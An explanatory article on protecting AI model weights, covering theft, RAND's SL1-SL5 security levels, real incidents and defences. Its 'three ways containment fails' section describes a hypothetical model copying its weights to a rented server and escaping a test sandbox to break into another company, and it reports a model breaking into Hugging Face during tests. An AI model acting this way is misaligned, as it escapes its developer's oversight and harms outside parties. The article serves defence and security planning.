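# Containing AI Model Weights: Protection Against Theft and Against a Model Escaping During Internal Use

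## What it means to contain a model

Containing an AI model means keeping its weights, and whatever the model does through its tools, inside the computer systems its developer intends. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it. Containment can fail if someone steals a copy of the weights, or if the model acts outside the systems where the company trains, tests and uses it. Either can happen before the company releases the model, so some developers have made containment a condition for training a model, not just for selling it.

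### Weights, training and agents

Today's large AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. A training algorithm sets the weights automatically by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the errors, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce them.

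The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is poorly prepared to handle requests. In post-training, developers refine it by fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Models learn to refuse to help with weapons mostly during post-training.

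Training runs of this size can crash, so engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. A laboratory therefore holds many versions of a model, including some from before it was trained to refuse harmful requests.

Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. The weights stay fixed during inference, and *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, notes that one checkpoint may serve millions of requests unchanged. It also notes that a popular model runs on rented chips in shared data centres, in many places at once. The weights have to be present wherever the model runs.

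By itself, a model only turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a model joined to software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a command line. The software runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, and the model continues with little or no human supervision. An agent's reach depends on which accounts, networks and files the software lets it use. To limit that reach, developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine whatever runs inside it.

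### Why a lost copy stays lost

A set of weights is an ordinary computer file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but *CloakLM* points out that a competitor who has the weights can reuse or fine-tune them at negligible cost. A thief would still need computers to run the model, but far fewer than training took. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the power to restrain advanced AI, considers it very likely that even a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a computing cluster that no authority monitors.

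When a company offers a model over the internet, it can close an abusive account, repair a flaw for everyone or turn the service off. It can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machine. The clearest evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. Hosting sites can take the weights down, which deters many casual users according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but people who have already downloaded them can keep them and post them elsewhere. Only a few people hold a stolen copy at first, so authorities might be able to stop it from spreading further, according to *The Closing Window*. They would have to learn of the theft quickly, and the thieves would have to be within their reach, which a foreign intelligence service usually is not.

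Once the weights leave the company, the safeguards can no longer be relied on either. The filters that screen requests and the staff who watch for misuse are part of the company's service, so a thief can run the model without them. The model's refusals are in the weights, but further training can remove them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes experiments that show this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged. Yang and colleagues needed about a hundred examples for a similar result. Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals.

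Since Llama 2, developers have looked for safeguards that are harder to remove. The most promising is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for an attacker to uncover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that this is ten times as effective as defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. OpenAI fine-tuned its own open-weight gpt-oss models for harm as a test and reported that they stayed below its high capability thresholds. This is real progress, but filtering helps least with the models whose theft would matter most. A developer that wants a model to be good at finding software flaws, say for defensive work, cannot filter that skill out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the safeguards of released models as relatively easy to remove.

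Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, took the same view of its own safety training in its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). The policy assumed that an attacker could almost certainly fine-tune the refusals away for less than 1% of the cost of training the model. It therefore classed a model by its underlying knowledge and abilities, regardless of what the model refused to write. It also counted a model as dangerous if it was dangerous at any stage of training, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run needs the same protection as the finished model.

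According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of a model's weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a thief has strong reasons to keep quiet and a company that discovers a theft has some reason to as well.

### Where the term comes from

In its September 2023 policy, Anthropic set out a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when they handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic considered two classes of risk at each level. Deployment risks arise from the active use of a model, including misuse by the company's own staff as well as by customers. Anthropic defined containment risks as those "that arise from merely possessing a powerful AI model". It gave two examples: a model that could enable the production of weapons of mass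 destruction if a malicious actor stole and used it, and a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use".

Deployment measures determined when the company could offer a model to users, while containment measures determined when it could safely train one or continue training it. The company committed to pause if the protections fell behind. Containment applied during training because it addressed the danger of "possessing" a model. If that danger begins as soon as the model exists, protections added at release are too late.

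Containment and deployment measures overlap, though, because a model can escape while it is being used internally. The control most likely to catch such an escape was a deployment measure, which called for logging all internal use and having staff monitor the logs for unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions. The containment measures for the next level of models were mostly meant to prevent theft, because Anthropic thought those models were unlikely to get past even simple barriers around their own weights. So the 2023 definition of containment covered both theft and escape, but the containment measures dealt mainly with theft.

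Later versions dropped the category. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had Deployment Standards and Security Standards. The Security Standards protected models against "malicious actors", which doesn't cover a model that escapes by its own actions. Under a separate requirement, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would have to identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats the theft of weights and the misbehaviour of AI systems in high-stakes settings as separate threats. The term "containment" is still useful because both dangers involve the same machines and some measures work against both. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the term for the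 emergency response after people have lost control of a system, such as shutting down networks, whereas the 2023 sense refers to what a developer does beforehand.

### Three ways containment fails

| Failure | Who acts | What leaves | Can the developer still switch the model off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | A person, outside or inside the company | A copy of the weights | Only its own copy |
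| Self-exfiltration | The model | A copy of the weights | Its own copy, and the other only with help from whoever runs the machines |
| Sandbox escape | The model | Commands and data, while the weights may stay put | Yes, if it notices |

Take an invented laboratory, Larkfield, which has finished training a model and has not released it.

Weight theft can start with an intruder who logs in with an engineer's stolen password, reaches a server that runs the model, and over several days sends out the weights in pieces that look like normal traffic. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) analyses this kind of attacker, who has access to the server but not the building and so must send the file out through the network. The attacker needs nearly all of the file, because part of a model is worth far less than the whole. An engineer who copies the weights onto a portable drive also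 commits weight theft, but doesn't need the network. In both cases, the stolen copy will keep running even if Larkfield shuts down every server it owns. In distillation, a competitor puts thousands of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers, which produces an imitation without taking the weights.

Now suppose that nobody breaks in, but Larkfield has the model working as an agent that manages its computing cluster, with access to the stored weights. Without any human intending it, the model rents a server elsewhere, copies its weights there and starts a second copy of itself. This is self-exfiltration. Larkfield can stop the original at once, but to stop the copy it has to find the server and persuade its owner to turn it off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes a small window in which this sort of response can work, while the system still depends on computers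 and networks that people can identify. The response would no longer work against a copy that could pay for more servers and spread to them. For a dangerous model that could do this, *The Closing Window* can point only to extreme countermeasures that the research institute RAND has explored, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet.

In the third case, Larkfield is testing how well the model can hack, using a practice target in a sandbox. The model finds a flaw in the software that links the sandbox to the rest of the network, gets onto the internet and breaks into another company's server. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during internal tests in 2026. In an escape like Larkfield's, the weights have not moved. The model is still running on Larkfield's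 own machines, so stopping inference there stops it. But that does not undo the break-in or remove any program the model has left on the other server. Someone also has to notice the escape first, which is harder when the agent is fast and the test was meant to run unattended.

One failure can lead to another. An escape from a sandbox may give a model the network access it needs to copy itself out, and a thief may run a stolen model as an agent with nobody in charge of it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control, lists both self-exfiltration and model theft as ways a power-seeking agent could get away from its developer.

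Theft, self-copying and sandbox escape need separate treatment because a defence against one may be useless against another. A cap on outgoing data hinders both theft and self-copying, since each requires moving terabytes. It does almost nothing to stop a sandbox escape, which may need only a few kilobytes of commands. Locks and staff vetting are among the protections RAND grades from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of the attacker, but they do not stop a model that already has valid credentials for its work.

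### Models at work inside the company

Self-exfiltration and sandbox escape can both start while a model is doing a job its developer gave it, often well before customers have access to it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. The paper expected the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and some never to be released. The interval before release can be weeks or months. Anthropic now commits to publishing a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed in public. This deadline would serve little purpose if models were always released within days.

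The work these models do gives them unusually broad access, which a customer's chatbot doesn't need. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the tasks that matter most: AI research, engineering, generating training data, running evaluations, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a model doing such tasks may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs, and it may call on other AI systems with minimal human oversight.

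Safeguards are often lighter as well, sometimes for good reason. To find out the worst a model can do, researchers have to test it without the filters that would block the attempt. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 policy that internal tools may be less restricted than its products. Outsiders mostly cannot tell which companies loosen restrictions internally, or by how much. Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies might run internal systems with incomplete guardrails and little scrutiny, but said there was no public evidence either way.

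One advantage of internal use for containment is that the company owns the machines and can record what happens on them. Anthropic plans to log all critical activities in its AI development and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. Its policy counts both staff and models as insiders.

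## Which attackers to defend against, and to what level

How much protection a developer needs depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. Measures that stop a hobbyist do little against an intelligence service, and measures that might stop an intelligence service are expensive and slow down everyone who works with the model. Companies and officials often discuss this choice using the SL1 to SL5 scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). To build the scale, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and six government information-security specialists. They listed the ways someone could steal weights, sorted attackers into classes, estimated what each class could do, and worked out what it would take to stop them.

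### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

Nevo and colleagues found 38 attack vectors, or methods of attack, that could bring an attacker closer to a company's weights. For each, they looked for a real attack that had used it. They kept a few vectors without public evidence, either because several experts vouched that someone had used them or because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely. The vectors fall into nine families.

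| Family | Vectors | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw its maker doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an engineer into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking the encryption that checks who a user is |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy |
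| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Sending a prompt that makes the server run the attacker's code |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from the hardware |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device, or breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with software the company installs |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting a spy hired |

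Strong defenses against one family of attacks don't make up for weak defenses against another. A company can encrypt its storage perfectly and still lose the weights because a researcher takes a bribe or someone leaves a spare copy on a poorly guarded server. Many of the routes are mundane. A USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device costs $180. In one case that RAND (2024) collected, the break-in at the password manager LastPass started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, even though a fix had been out for more than two years.

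The list is probably too short. Many of the national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew about had never become public. Estimates based only on publicly known attacks will therefore underestimate the most capable attackers.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels

Nevo and colleagues sort operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, rather than sorting the people who carry them out. A skilled hacker group counts as OC2 when it looks for easy victims and can count as OC3 when it makes a serious effort against one company. They define each security level by the class of operation it should stop.

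| Level | Should stop | Rough size of the operation | Vectors with more than a 20% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | 10 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | 15 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | 29 |
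| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 37 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | 38 |

The last column is a count of the report's feasibility scores. Experts judged how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). They revised the scores over several rounds and debated them in person at workshops. Nevo and colleagues then chose scores roughly in the middle of the experts' opinions and rejected any claim that known attacks contradicted. Where a vector scored above 1 for a class, they included defences against it in the level meant to stop that class.

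These scores are easy to read too much into because the experts imagined an attack on an average technology company with SL1 protection, not a well-defended laboratory. They counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker nearer to the weights, even with several steps remaining. They also scored the most capable attacker in each class, which matters most for OC3 because it includes attackers as different as a criminal gang and a disgruntled researcher. Nevo and colleagues grouped the two because robust defences against them cost about the same.

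The biggest jump in the table is from 15 vectors for the lone professional to 29 for the syndicate or insider. Nine vectors score above 1 only for states (the report's text counts eight). They include getting a spy hired, pressuring the company through its investors or partners, and seizing the building by force. A company needs to address these nine only if it wants to defend against states.

Each level is defined by the attackers a system can stop, so a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers. For each level RAND also published a benchmark, a list of measures that should roughly achieve that result. The benchmarks require two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND did not intend them as a standard, and a company could implement every measure and still fail to stop the attackers in question. A claim that a company is "at SL3" is therefore ambiguous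 unless it specifies whether the company has implemented the benchmark or can likely stop OC3 attackers. SL5 is defined more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations, and RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet build one.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The figures for states are therefore much less certain than those for criminals.

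AI has also blurred the classes since 2024. Riley (2026) reports in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* that Anthropic has found one person can now do what used to take a government. Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that in September 2026 participants in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT. RAND defines the classes by what an operation can do, and headcount is only a rough guide to that, so a lone hacker with this kind of help moves up the scale. But AI supplies only skill and labour, not legal cover, access to a country's telephone network or agents who can walk into a building. A lone operator may soon match a state at finding zero-days and still lack most of the state's other routes of attack.

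### What thieves have taken so far

Outsiders are publicly known to have obtained the weights of a leading model in only one case, or arguably two. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In early 2024, an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model. Nobody had to break in either time, because the people involved already had copies. The Llama leak is therefore consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that no theft of weights had been confirmed by the end of 2025.

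The other well-known cases involved know-how rather than weights. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from a staff discussion forum. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files described the chips and software of Google's AI data centres. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

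Protecting weights would not have prevented either loss. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) therefore extends the 2024 framework to the methods and design knowledge behind a model, and defines 44 attack vectors and five levels of its own. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation. Weights are easier to guard, partly because a two-terabyte file can't leak that way.

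In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos, a model it considered too useful to hackers for general release, to a small group of large companies that included Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) reports that a small group of unauthorised users also got access. Miller describes access to the model, which a company can shut off, rather than theft of its weights.

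Insiders and authorised recipients account for most of these losses, and RAND's experts also generally agreed that insiders are a major risk. But the record is skewed because a public leak is far easier to notice than a secret theft.

### Choosing a level for one model

RAND did not specify which security level a given model needs. Its report lists factors to consider: the model's abilities, whether they threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can get comparable abilities elsewhere. Suppose Larkfield, the invented laboratory, has to choose a level for a new model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

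Deciding which attackers to defend against starts with the harm a stolen model could do. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours during testing. He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). If Larkfield's model is nearly as good, a thief who had removed its refusals could use it to attack hospitals, banks and ministries. However, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the US government that the Mythos models were good at such work but "not uniquely good". If they are right, an attacker gains less from stealing the weights than it seems, because they could get something similar without stealing. Larkfield should run the same hacking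 tests on its own model and on the best model that anyone can download, and count only the difference as harm from theft.

Larkfield then asks who would try to steal the model. Criminals could make money from it, so Larkfield needs at least SL3. States are likely to try as well. In late 2025, as CyberScoop reported, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese hackers had tricked Claude into helping with an espionage campaign against more than 30 organisations. The hackers used Claude even though Anthropic could monitor them and cut off their access. Having their own copy of a model would remove both risks, so Larkfield should expect ordinary state operations against it and aim for SL4.

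Whether to aim for SL5 is harder to decide. An OC5 operation can cost up to $1 billion, so even a rich state reserves it for a few targets. It makes sense for a state that can't build a comparable model soon enough, or that expects to steal much else in the same operation. If Larkfield's model is among the two or three best in the world, at least one state probably fits that description. If it trails the leaders, a state willing to spend that much would target their models instead.

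Larkfield also has to allow for repeated attempts, because a defence that "likely" stops one operation may well not stop an attacker who keeps trying. RAND's scores concern a single operation, but the top states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year. If each attempt on Larkfield had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At 1% per attempt, it would be 18%. These figures are rough, since both sides learn from a failure and real attempts are therefore not independent.

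The answer would be different for a second Larkfield model, a customer-service assistant no better than models anyone can download. Stealing it would hurt Larkfield's business and hardly anyone else. SL2 would be enough, or SL3 if the company worries that departing employees might take a copy to a competitor.

Larkfield has settled on SL4 for the first model but probably can't reach that level in time, because some of the measures take years. RAND generally advises getting the controls for one level working well before paying for the next. But if a company has to climb several levels quickly, RAND suggests starting the slowest measures early, alongside the simpler ones.

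### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level at which a company should be able to keep out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. The placement comes from two unnamed people who knew the results, according to Georgakopoulos (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

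Anthropic disputed this account of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). This is a fair complaint about precision, because an outsider can't easily tell how many employees can copy the weights or whether anyone would notice if one of them did. Details like these separate a company just above SL3 from one just below it.

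The larger charge still stands, though, because Anthropic had already conceded it. In its August 2026 risk report, by Faisal's account, Anthropic described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain new zero-days. It admitted that it did not yet adequately protect models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4, and said that no other frontier developer met the bar either and that it was spending heavily to reach it.

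Excluding those state attackers rules out SL4 and SL5. Excluding insiders matters for SL3 because OC3 includes them, and RAND's example is a senior member of the research team. If Anthropic's "sophisticated insiders" include such a person, Anthropic falls short of SL3 by its own account. The phrase might instead cover only insiders whom an outside organisation has recruited. Even so, RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers a 60% to 80% chance of getting help from inside an average technology company through bribery or extortion, so states aren't the only attackers who could recruit insiders. This evidence suggests that "at or just below SL3" is about right for Anthropic. There is less evidence about OpenAI.

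Other developers are probably no better protected, and some may be much worse. Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI told The Washington Times in 2024 that security was "far lower" at laboratories smaller than companies such as Google and Microsoft. However, RAND's 2026 report suggests that most frontier developers may already have many of the lower-level measures in place.

The companies have an obvious reason to stop there. According to Rosen, going further would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and letting fewer employees near sensitive information, which could slow the development of new models. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser whom RAND had consulted for its 2024 report, as saying the laboratories "should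 frankly be required to do a lot more". A requirement would make the slowdown easier to accept, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors.

### Whether anyone can keep out a top state

Many people in security would say that this effort is wasted against the attackers who matter most, because no private company can hold off a leading state that really wants something. RAND's 2024 report partly supports this view. It concluded that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

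A 2025 report that Harris co-wrote also warned that thieves could steal models from today's top AI data centres, and probably from the ones that OpenAI's Stargate project was then building. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes Harris's fear that companies could end up with dozens of sites that "can't be retrofitted" to the necessary standard. If that is right, a company that delays planning for SL5 may build data centres that cannot be upgraded to meet it.

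Levels below SL5 are still useful, partly because most would-be thieves are less capable than the top states. Even those states can manage only a handful of top-priority operations at a time. To steal a model from a company at SL4, such a state would have to use one of these operations and give up another target. It may also have to use zero-days it was saving, and it could lose them if the victim discovers the attack.

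A company needs to protect its weights only for as long as they would give a thief something unavailable elsewhere. For most models, it is enough to make theft unlikely over the next two years, which is much easier than making it impossible.

The objection does hold for the few models that a leading state would rank among its highest priorities. SL4 is not meant to stop an operation of that priority, and nobody can honestly promise to protect such a model while it serves customers over the internet. A developer planning one should account for the real possibility of state theft before training it. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, and the risk is even greater in a country whose own intelligence services use state power against domestic companies.

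### Open models and distillation

Another objection is that theft hardly matters any more, since a rival can get nearly the same thing legally, or at least more easily. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that China has embraced open-weight models, and that researchers say this is closing the gap in AI capabilities with the United States. The security news site teiss describes Chinese open models such as GLM-5.2 as nearly rivalling those of OpenAI and Anthropic in coding and agent work.

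A rival can also distil a model by training its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In 2024 RAND's experts had given distillation at most a 40% chance of success for criminals and ordinary state operations, and 40% to 60% for top-priority state operations, but they marked it as an attack whose nature could change very quickly. Campaigns on the scale Anthropic describes suggest that determined companies now find distillation worth doing, whether or not the results would meet RAND's definition of success.

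Distillation is still a poor substitute for theft. It produces only an imitation, and the copier has to query the company's service, where the company can limit queries, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. More importantly, nobody outside the company can distil a model that is used only internally. On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that recent, undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, Faisal reports. Someone who stole the weights of a model capable of such discoveries could use it to make them again, without waiting for a release.

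A lead of a few months can also matter a lot. If a new model finds thousands of serious flaws in common software, the defenders who get it first can fix many of them before attackers have anything similar. A theft in the first week would eliminate that head start, while an open model that catches up half a year later would arrive after much of the repair work was done.

The objection is right about older models. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, guarding the old weights protects little besides the company's investment. RAND excludes published models from its scheme for the same reason. Larkfield should therefore repeat its comparison with the best open-weight models every few months. When one of them catches up with Larkfield's hacking model, the company can lower the protection on its own model to an ordinary commercial level and put the effort into protecting the successor.

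## Protecting the weights from outsiders and insiders

Larkfield, the invented laboratory, has chosen SL4 for its hacking model. It makes sense for its security team to find the copies of the weights first, then restrict what people can do with them, and then turn to encryption, suppliers, staff and buildings, although the slowest of these later steps need an early start. Starting with special chips and shielded rooms would waste money, because these protect only the copies that the team knows about.

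### Copies and storage

Developing a model produces many copies of it. The training system saves checkpoints, a researcher copies one to another server for an experiment, and engineers load the finished model onto the machines that run it. A thief will target the weights wherever they are least protected. Nevo and colleagues list five settings in which a company may have to protect the same weights: training, research, internal use, a public service and a customer's own premises.

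At SL2, RAND's benchmark requires a company to keep weights on servers, not laptops, and to either block stray copies or search for them regularly. At SL3, the weights must sit in a few central locations, on machines used for nothing else and by no other organisation. This rules out ordinary cloud hosting, where customers share machines. Employees can no longer make their own copies. At most 20 people can make a full copy, and several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each new one. At SL4, the storage must be physically separate from everything else, which RAND suspects no standard cloud service can offer.

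Centralising the weights removes forgotten copies from poorly guarded servers and leaves a known set of copies for later controls to protect. Researchers who used to copy a file now have to request a place on a shared system and wait for it. Centralising fails if the search for existing copies misses one, such as an old backup or a compressed version under another name. Some companies also plant a fake copy of the weights on a server nobody has reason to visit, so that opening it sets off an alarm. RAND includes these decoys at SL3 but notes that many experts think they don't work.

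### Interfaces and approvals

Storing the weights centrally does little to protect them if hundreds of people can read the file. From SL3 upwards, even authorised users can therefore no longer read the weights directly, and RAND suggests three ways for them to work without that access.

One way to let people use a model without exposing its weights is to offer only functions that the security team has checked. A user sends text and gets text back, or a researcher fine-tunes the model by sending in examples and error signals. Such functions are hard to secure. If one returns a single weight, an engineer can call it a trillion times to copy the rest. A researcher who can choose any loss function (the number that training tries to reduce) can write one whose value reveals a weight. Alternatively, researchers can run any code on a server that lets out very little data. For the most flexible work,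 they can use a room with no network connection or electronic devices, and leave with only what they remember or write down. Keeping devices out of that room will get harder as they shrink.

RAND would limit access to the trickle server to 100 people and access to the isolated room to 50. Some of its experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Good interfaces make the exact number matter much less, because 100 people who can each extract very little are less dangerous than ten who can copy the weights.

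These three arrangements greatly slow down people who study the inside of the model, including some who work on safety. Popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research (working out how a model produces its answers) give full access to the weights, so according to RAND they satisfy none of the arrangements.

Someone still has to maintain the interface, and anyone who can rewrite it can use it to steal the weights. At SL3, two people must approve every change to sensitive code, and nobody has permanent access. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change and making it. Without the delay, an intruder who controlled two employees' laptops could propose a change and approve it overnight. SL4 also moves the interface onto simple, special-purpose hardware that can't run other programs, so an attacker who breaks into the server can't reprogram the interface.

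Two-person approval stops a thief who has stolen one account or bribed one engineer, but it fails if two people collude or if a reviewer approves everything a trusted colleague sends. It also fails if the software lets people bypass it, for example through an emergency option to submit code without review, which engineers will want to keep for outages.

### Encryption at rest and in use

Encrypting the stored weights makes a stolen disk useless to anyone without the key. RAND expects this from SL2 onwards, with the keys kept in a separate management system. Encryption is cheap and researchers hardly notice it. However, chips compute on unencrypted numbers, so a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. An intruder who controls the server can copy them at that point.

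Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by decrypting the weights inside a protected part of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the server can't read. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how this should work on an AI accelerator, the kind of chip that trains and runs large models. At startup, the accelerator checks that its built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature. It records what it has loaded and signs the record with a key fixed in the hardware. Another computer checks this record, a step called attestation, before sending any sensitive data. The data arrives encrypted. The accelerator blocks the main computer from its memory, decrypts the data, and runs only code that the company has approved and signed. It encrypts whatever has to stay secret before it lets the main computer back in. Even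 an administrator with full control of the server then sees only encrypted weights and the model's answers.

RAND's experts agreed on the value of confidential computing more than on almost anything else, but in 2024 it was not ready for full use on AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues still found large gaps in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depended on a protected area in the server's main processor, so the accelerator could not provide either protection on its own. Commercial products were also not designed to resist physical attacks. They help against a remote intruder with administrator rights, but Larkfield can't count on them against a technician who opens the server and attaches a probe.

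Even if each signed operation is safe by itself, an attacker who controls the order of operations might combine several to get the weights out. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, addresses this by having the accelerator accept tasks only in an approved sequence. Another option is to merge operations into larger blocks that engineers have verified as leak-proof. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software more complicated. Requiring signed code also keeps researchers from trying out commands interactively, because every program must be tested and signed first.

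For SL5, RAND proposed a sealed device that would hold the weights and allow only inference and limited fine-tuning. It would work like the hardware that companies vouching for websites' identities use to guard their master keys. RAND knew of nobody who had built one for AI. Even a perfect device would not prevent distillation.

### Hardware and software suppliers

All of these controls run on equipment and code that somebody else made. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker who alters a chip in the factory can install a back door that bypasses every other defence. A compromised software library could do much the same for far less money.

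SL3 requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself. SL4 allows only approved programs on machines with access, and requires audits of the code inside the hardware. In 2024 RAND called network cards and graphics processors, the usual AI accelerators, a particularly large gap. It also expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review, because each depends on so many other packages. Larkfield would have to either put great effort into securing one or write its own, and its researchers would lose tools they know. SL5 requires all software to come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source, such as a country's national security agencies.

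Audits and certificates can't prove that a supplier's products are free of tampering. RAND's SL4 benchmark uses SLSA, a scheme for tracing how software was built, but warns that SLSA doesn't show whether the supplier put something malicious in the code. The draft SL5 standard asks companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, but a sample could easily miss a few altered chips. Using two suppliers helps in some places. For network links between sites, the draft requires two encryption devices in series, from different makers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

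The draft also treats training data as part of the supply chain, because outsiders can plant text that makes a model misbehave later, perhaps by sabotaging research or helping to leak weights. It requires new data to stay in a separate area until it has been screened. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no available screening works well against a sophisticated attacker.

### Staff

Vetting is aimed at people whom the technical controls have to let in. At SL3, RAND's benchmark includes background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to sensitive systems. Colleagues are a good source of warnings. In almost 40% of the employee data theft convictions examined in a US Department of Defense study, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. SL4 vetting is modelled on the US military's programme for people who handle nuclear weapons.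 The company also vets its investors and tells employees whom to contact outside it, such as the FBI, if they suspect a senior manager.

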